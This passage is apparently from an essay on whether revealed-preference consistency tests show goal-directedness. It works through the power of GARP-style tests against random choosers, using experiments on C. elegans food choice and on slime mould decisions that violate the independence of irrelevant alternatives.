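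However, these are averages over groups. Each worm met only one combination of densities, so no worm could contradict itself. Katzen and colleagues found a consistent pattern in a population, which doesn't show that each worm is consistent.

### How often a random chooser would pass

The economist Gary Becker showed in 1962 that a group's average choices can look orderly even when its members choose at random. If every consumer picks at random from what they can afford, they will still buy less of a good on average after its price rises, because they can afford less of it. Similarly, if each worm had divided its pumps between the two streams at random, the average would have been about half in each at every price. A worm maximising h × m would also divide its pumps equally, so the group would have passed the test even if no worm preferred anything.

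In the real worms, by contrast, the average share changed with the prices and with training, which is much better evidence against random choice than the absence of violations.

In 1987 another economist, Stephen Bronars, proposed measuring the power of a consistency test by how often random choices would fail it. If the subject in the fruit example splits its $4 at random between the two fruits each day, and can buy fractions of a fruit, its purchases conflict only if it buys more than 4/3 apples, of a possible two, on the first day and more than 4/3 bananas on the second. Each has a probability of 1/3, so a random subject fails 1/9 of the time and passes 89% of the time.

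Katzen and colleagues calculated that a random chooser would pass the test in their own experiment 87% of the time. The experiment used only seven budgets, two of them near the edge of the range. A random chooser would pass only 6% of the time with an eleven-budget design from *GARP for Kids*, a study of how consistent choice changes with age and mathematical ability.

If a consistent chooser always passes, we can calculate from these figures how strongly a pass supports consistency over random choice. A pass on the seven budgets multiplies the odds of consistency by 1/0.87 ≈ 1.15, which is 0.2 bits of evidence. For comparison, the table includes the earlier test, which uses every pair of ten options and no prices. Katzen and colleagues mention that male fruit flies choosing between females of ten inbred strains produced a ranking.

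| Test | Chance of passing without preferences | Evidence from a pass (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Fruit on two days | 89% | 0.17 |
| Seven budgets | 87% | 0.20 |
| Eleven budgets | 6% | 4.1 |
| Every pair of ten options | about 1 in 10 million | 23 |
| Any of the budget tests, on a rock | 100% | 0 |

A pebble stuck between the two streams, with half of its surface in each, shows why a rock always passes. If we count surface as spending, half the pebble's budget goes to each food whatever the prices. This split maximises h × m however many budgets are tested. The pebble also obeys the law of demand, because when a stream is twice as dense, which halves the price of its food, twice as many bacteria wash over the pebble.

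A rock buys nothing, and it passes too. Chambers and Echenique define a subject's budget as whatever it spent, so the rock's budget is zero. Nothing was ever cheaper than what it "bought", so its record contains no conflicts. The record fits a utility function that rises with every good, because a subject that wanted more of everything but had no money would also buy nothing. Assuming that more is better therefore rules out the constant utility function for a subject that spends, but it doesn't stop a rock from passing. The rock would fail if we counted unspent money in its budget, but only because we had assumed that it could spend the money and wanted to.

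The worms respond to thinner food differently from the pebble. When both streams carried the same familiar food, halving its concentration cut the worms' consumption to about a quarter. The consumption of the pebble, or of a mechanical pump running at a constant speed, would have fallen to a half. The worms' consumption fell further because they also pumped more slowly in thinner food.

### A rule for swinging the head

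A simple rule would be enough to make a worm consistent. Katzen and colleagues prove that GARP holds whenever the share of pumps spent on the better food never falls as that food becomes denser relative to the other. A direct violation would require two budget lines that cross, with the worm eating more of the better food under the budget where that food is relatively less dense. But when the lines cross, the better food's absolute density is higher under the other budget. The rule makes the worm's share of pumps on the better food at least as large under that budget, so the worm eats more of it. With only two foods, every longer chain of conflicting choices includes a direct conflict between two of them, so the rule excludes longer chains too.

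They never tested worms on the eleven budgets. They fitted a smooth curve to the worms' choices on the seven budgets, used it to predict choices on the eleven, and estimated that the worms would pass with a probability of at least 98%. But the curve always rises as the better food gets cheaper, so the proof implies that its predictions had to pass, apart from sampling noise. The estimate is therefore not a second, harder test of the worms.

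The worm can follow this rule without comparing bundles of food. It pumps at nearly the same rate in both streams, so its consumption depends mainly on how long its head stays in each. Sensory neurons could control that time by cutting short the head's swings towards the worse food. Katzen and colleagues recorded from one such neuron, AWC, and found that it became active when the worse food replaced the better. Its activity didn't track the worm's preference, the utility of what the worm ate or the value of either food. They did not record from the other neurons that respond to food, so one of those could carry a signal for utility.

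The experiment also leaves open what the worms were maximising. If it was total food, the amount of better food, or growth rate under a simple model, they should have fed almost entirely on one side, and generally they didn't. They may benefit from a mixed diet, or they may keep checking the other side in case it improves. They may also be unable to stop swinging their heads, in which case part of the fitted utility function describes how they move. This adds to the ambiguity of inferred rewards, because we can't tell from even a good fit which features of the function reflect a goal.

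The device description "swing further towards the better food" is about as short as the utility function, so consistent choice alone doesn't establish that the worm is better described as an agent. Experiments that change the consequences of eating are more informative. Katzen and colleagues cite work in which newly hatched worms gathered equally at both foods and came to favour the better one over about a day. In other experiments, pairing the less popular food with cocaine or methamphetamine reversed the worms' preference. This is close to the evidence that Kenton and colleagues ask for, because the worms' rule for choosing between foods changed with the consequences of eating them. Mutants with little dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, showed no effect of training. Katzen and colleagues allow that the worms might partly have become habituated or sensitised to the foods, without learning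 which was better.

*C. elegans food choice exhibits effort discounting-like behavior*, from December 2025, reports that worms devalue food that is difficult to eat, in the way economic models predict. A simple mechanism could explain this result too, because the worms may leave patches of easy and difficult food at different rates.

The worms are less consistent when choosing between smells. Their choices between pairs of attractive odours mostly fit a ranking, but with many exceptions, and *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces such inconsistencies to single sensory neurons. The utility function that Katzen and colleagues fitted covers only two foods in one apparatus, and given these inconsistencies, we can't assume that it is part of a larger one covering everything the worm does.

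### A slime mould and a third food

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single cell with many nuclei and no neurons. It can spread into a large mat, and it finds food by sending out tendrils. Latty and Beekman (2010), in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, tested whether its choices were transitive and whether they depended on the other options available.

Light damages the mould, so Latty and Beekman could make it choose between richer food in the light and poorer food in the dark. Yong reports in *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans* that it went equally often to a dish with 3% oatmeal in the dark and to one with 5% oatmeal under a bright light. The experimenters then added a dish with 1% oatmeal in the dark. The mould largely ignored this dish, which was plainly worse than the other dark one. But about 80% of the moulds now went to the 3% dish and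 about 20% to the 5% dish.

Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?* describes the effect in starved moulds but, unlike the other account, says they already preferred one of the two original foods. In both accounts, adding a worse food led the moulds to choose one of the original foods more often. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the condition that a choice between two options should not depend on whether a third, inferior one is present. The mould's choices between pairs of foods were still transitive, so an experiment with only pairs would not have revealed the violation.

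Many inverse methods use a model of noisy choice in which the odds between two options depend only on the utilities of those two options. In Yong's figures, the odds are 1 to 1 without the third dish and 4 to 1 with it, so no fixed utilities for the foods can fit both under this model. Fixed utilities could still fit if the mould were indifferent between the two foods and broke ties differently when the third was present, but they would not predict which of the two it chooses.

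We could also treat "3% oatmeal with a poor dish nearby" as a separate outcome, as Broome did with Maurice's reasons for staying at home. There is a biological reason to take this seriously. *Natural selection can favour 'irrational' behaviour* (2014) shows that an animal that gets food at the highest possible rate can violate both transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. The available options may indicate what food will be available soon, so an inferior option can matter even if the animal never eats it. A poor patch, for example, might be a sign that waiting for something better is a bad idea. This may not explain the oatmeal result, but it shows that failing a consistency test doesn't prove a lack of goals.

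A rock surrounded by the same three dishes would pass, because adding the third would not change its behaviour. The mould could fail only because its movements depend on what it is offered.

Yong explains how a cell without a brain can respond in this way. Each part of the mould contracts rhythmically, faster near food and more slowly near light, and pushes fluid to the other parts. Together, these contractions move the whole cell. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* focuses on positive feedback, in which movement towards an option encourages more movement towards it. It also notes that colonies of house-hunting *Temnothorax* ants, which also decide collectively, are in some situations immune to the effect of a third option.

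*Decision-making in light-trapped slime molds involves active mechanical processes* (2025) uses blue light to confine slime moulds and studies how their contractions redistribute their mass as they explore. Earlier work on the outcomes of their decisions had left this question open. *Continual decision‐making dynamics across biological organisms*, a review from December 2025, describes decision-like behaviour in other organisms without neurons, including the single-celled paramecium, pea plants and creeping cinquefoil.

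According to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of slime mould research, simple movement towards or away from a stimulus could produce most of the mould's choices between options that differ in one respect, such as temperature or food concentration. Other results are harder to explain this way. When two routes of different lengths connected the same food sources, the mould chose the shorter one, apparently based on the ratio of their lengths. In *Decision-making without a brain*, Reid, MacDonald and colleagues (2016) gave the mould a two-armed bandit problem, in which the subject must sample two options repeatedly to learn which gives the greater reward. They found that the mould compares the options and combines information from many samples, which a reflex responding only to the present stimulus couldn't do.
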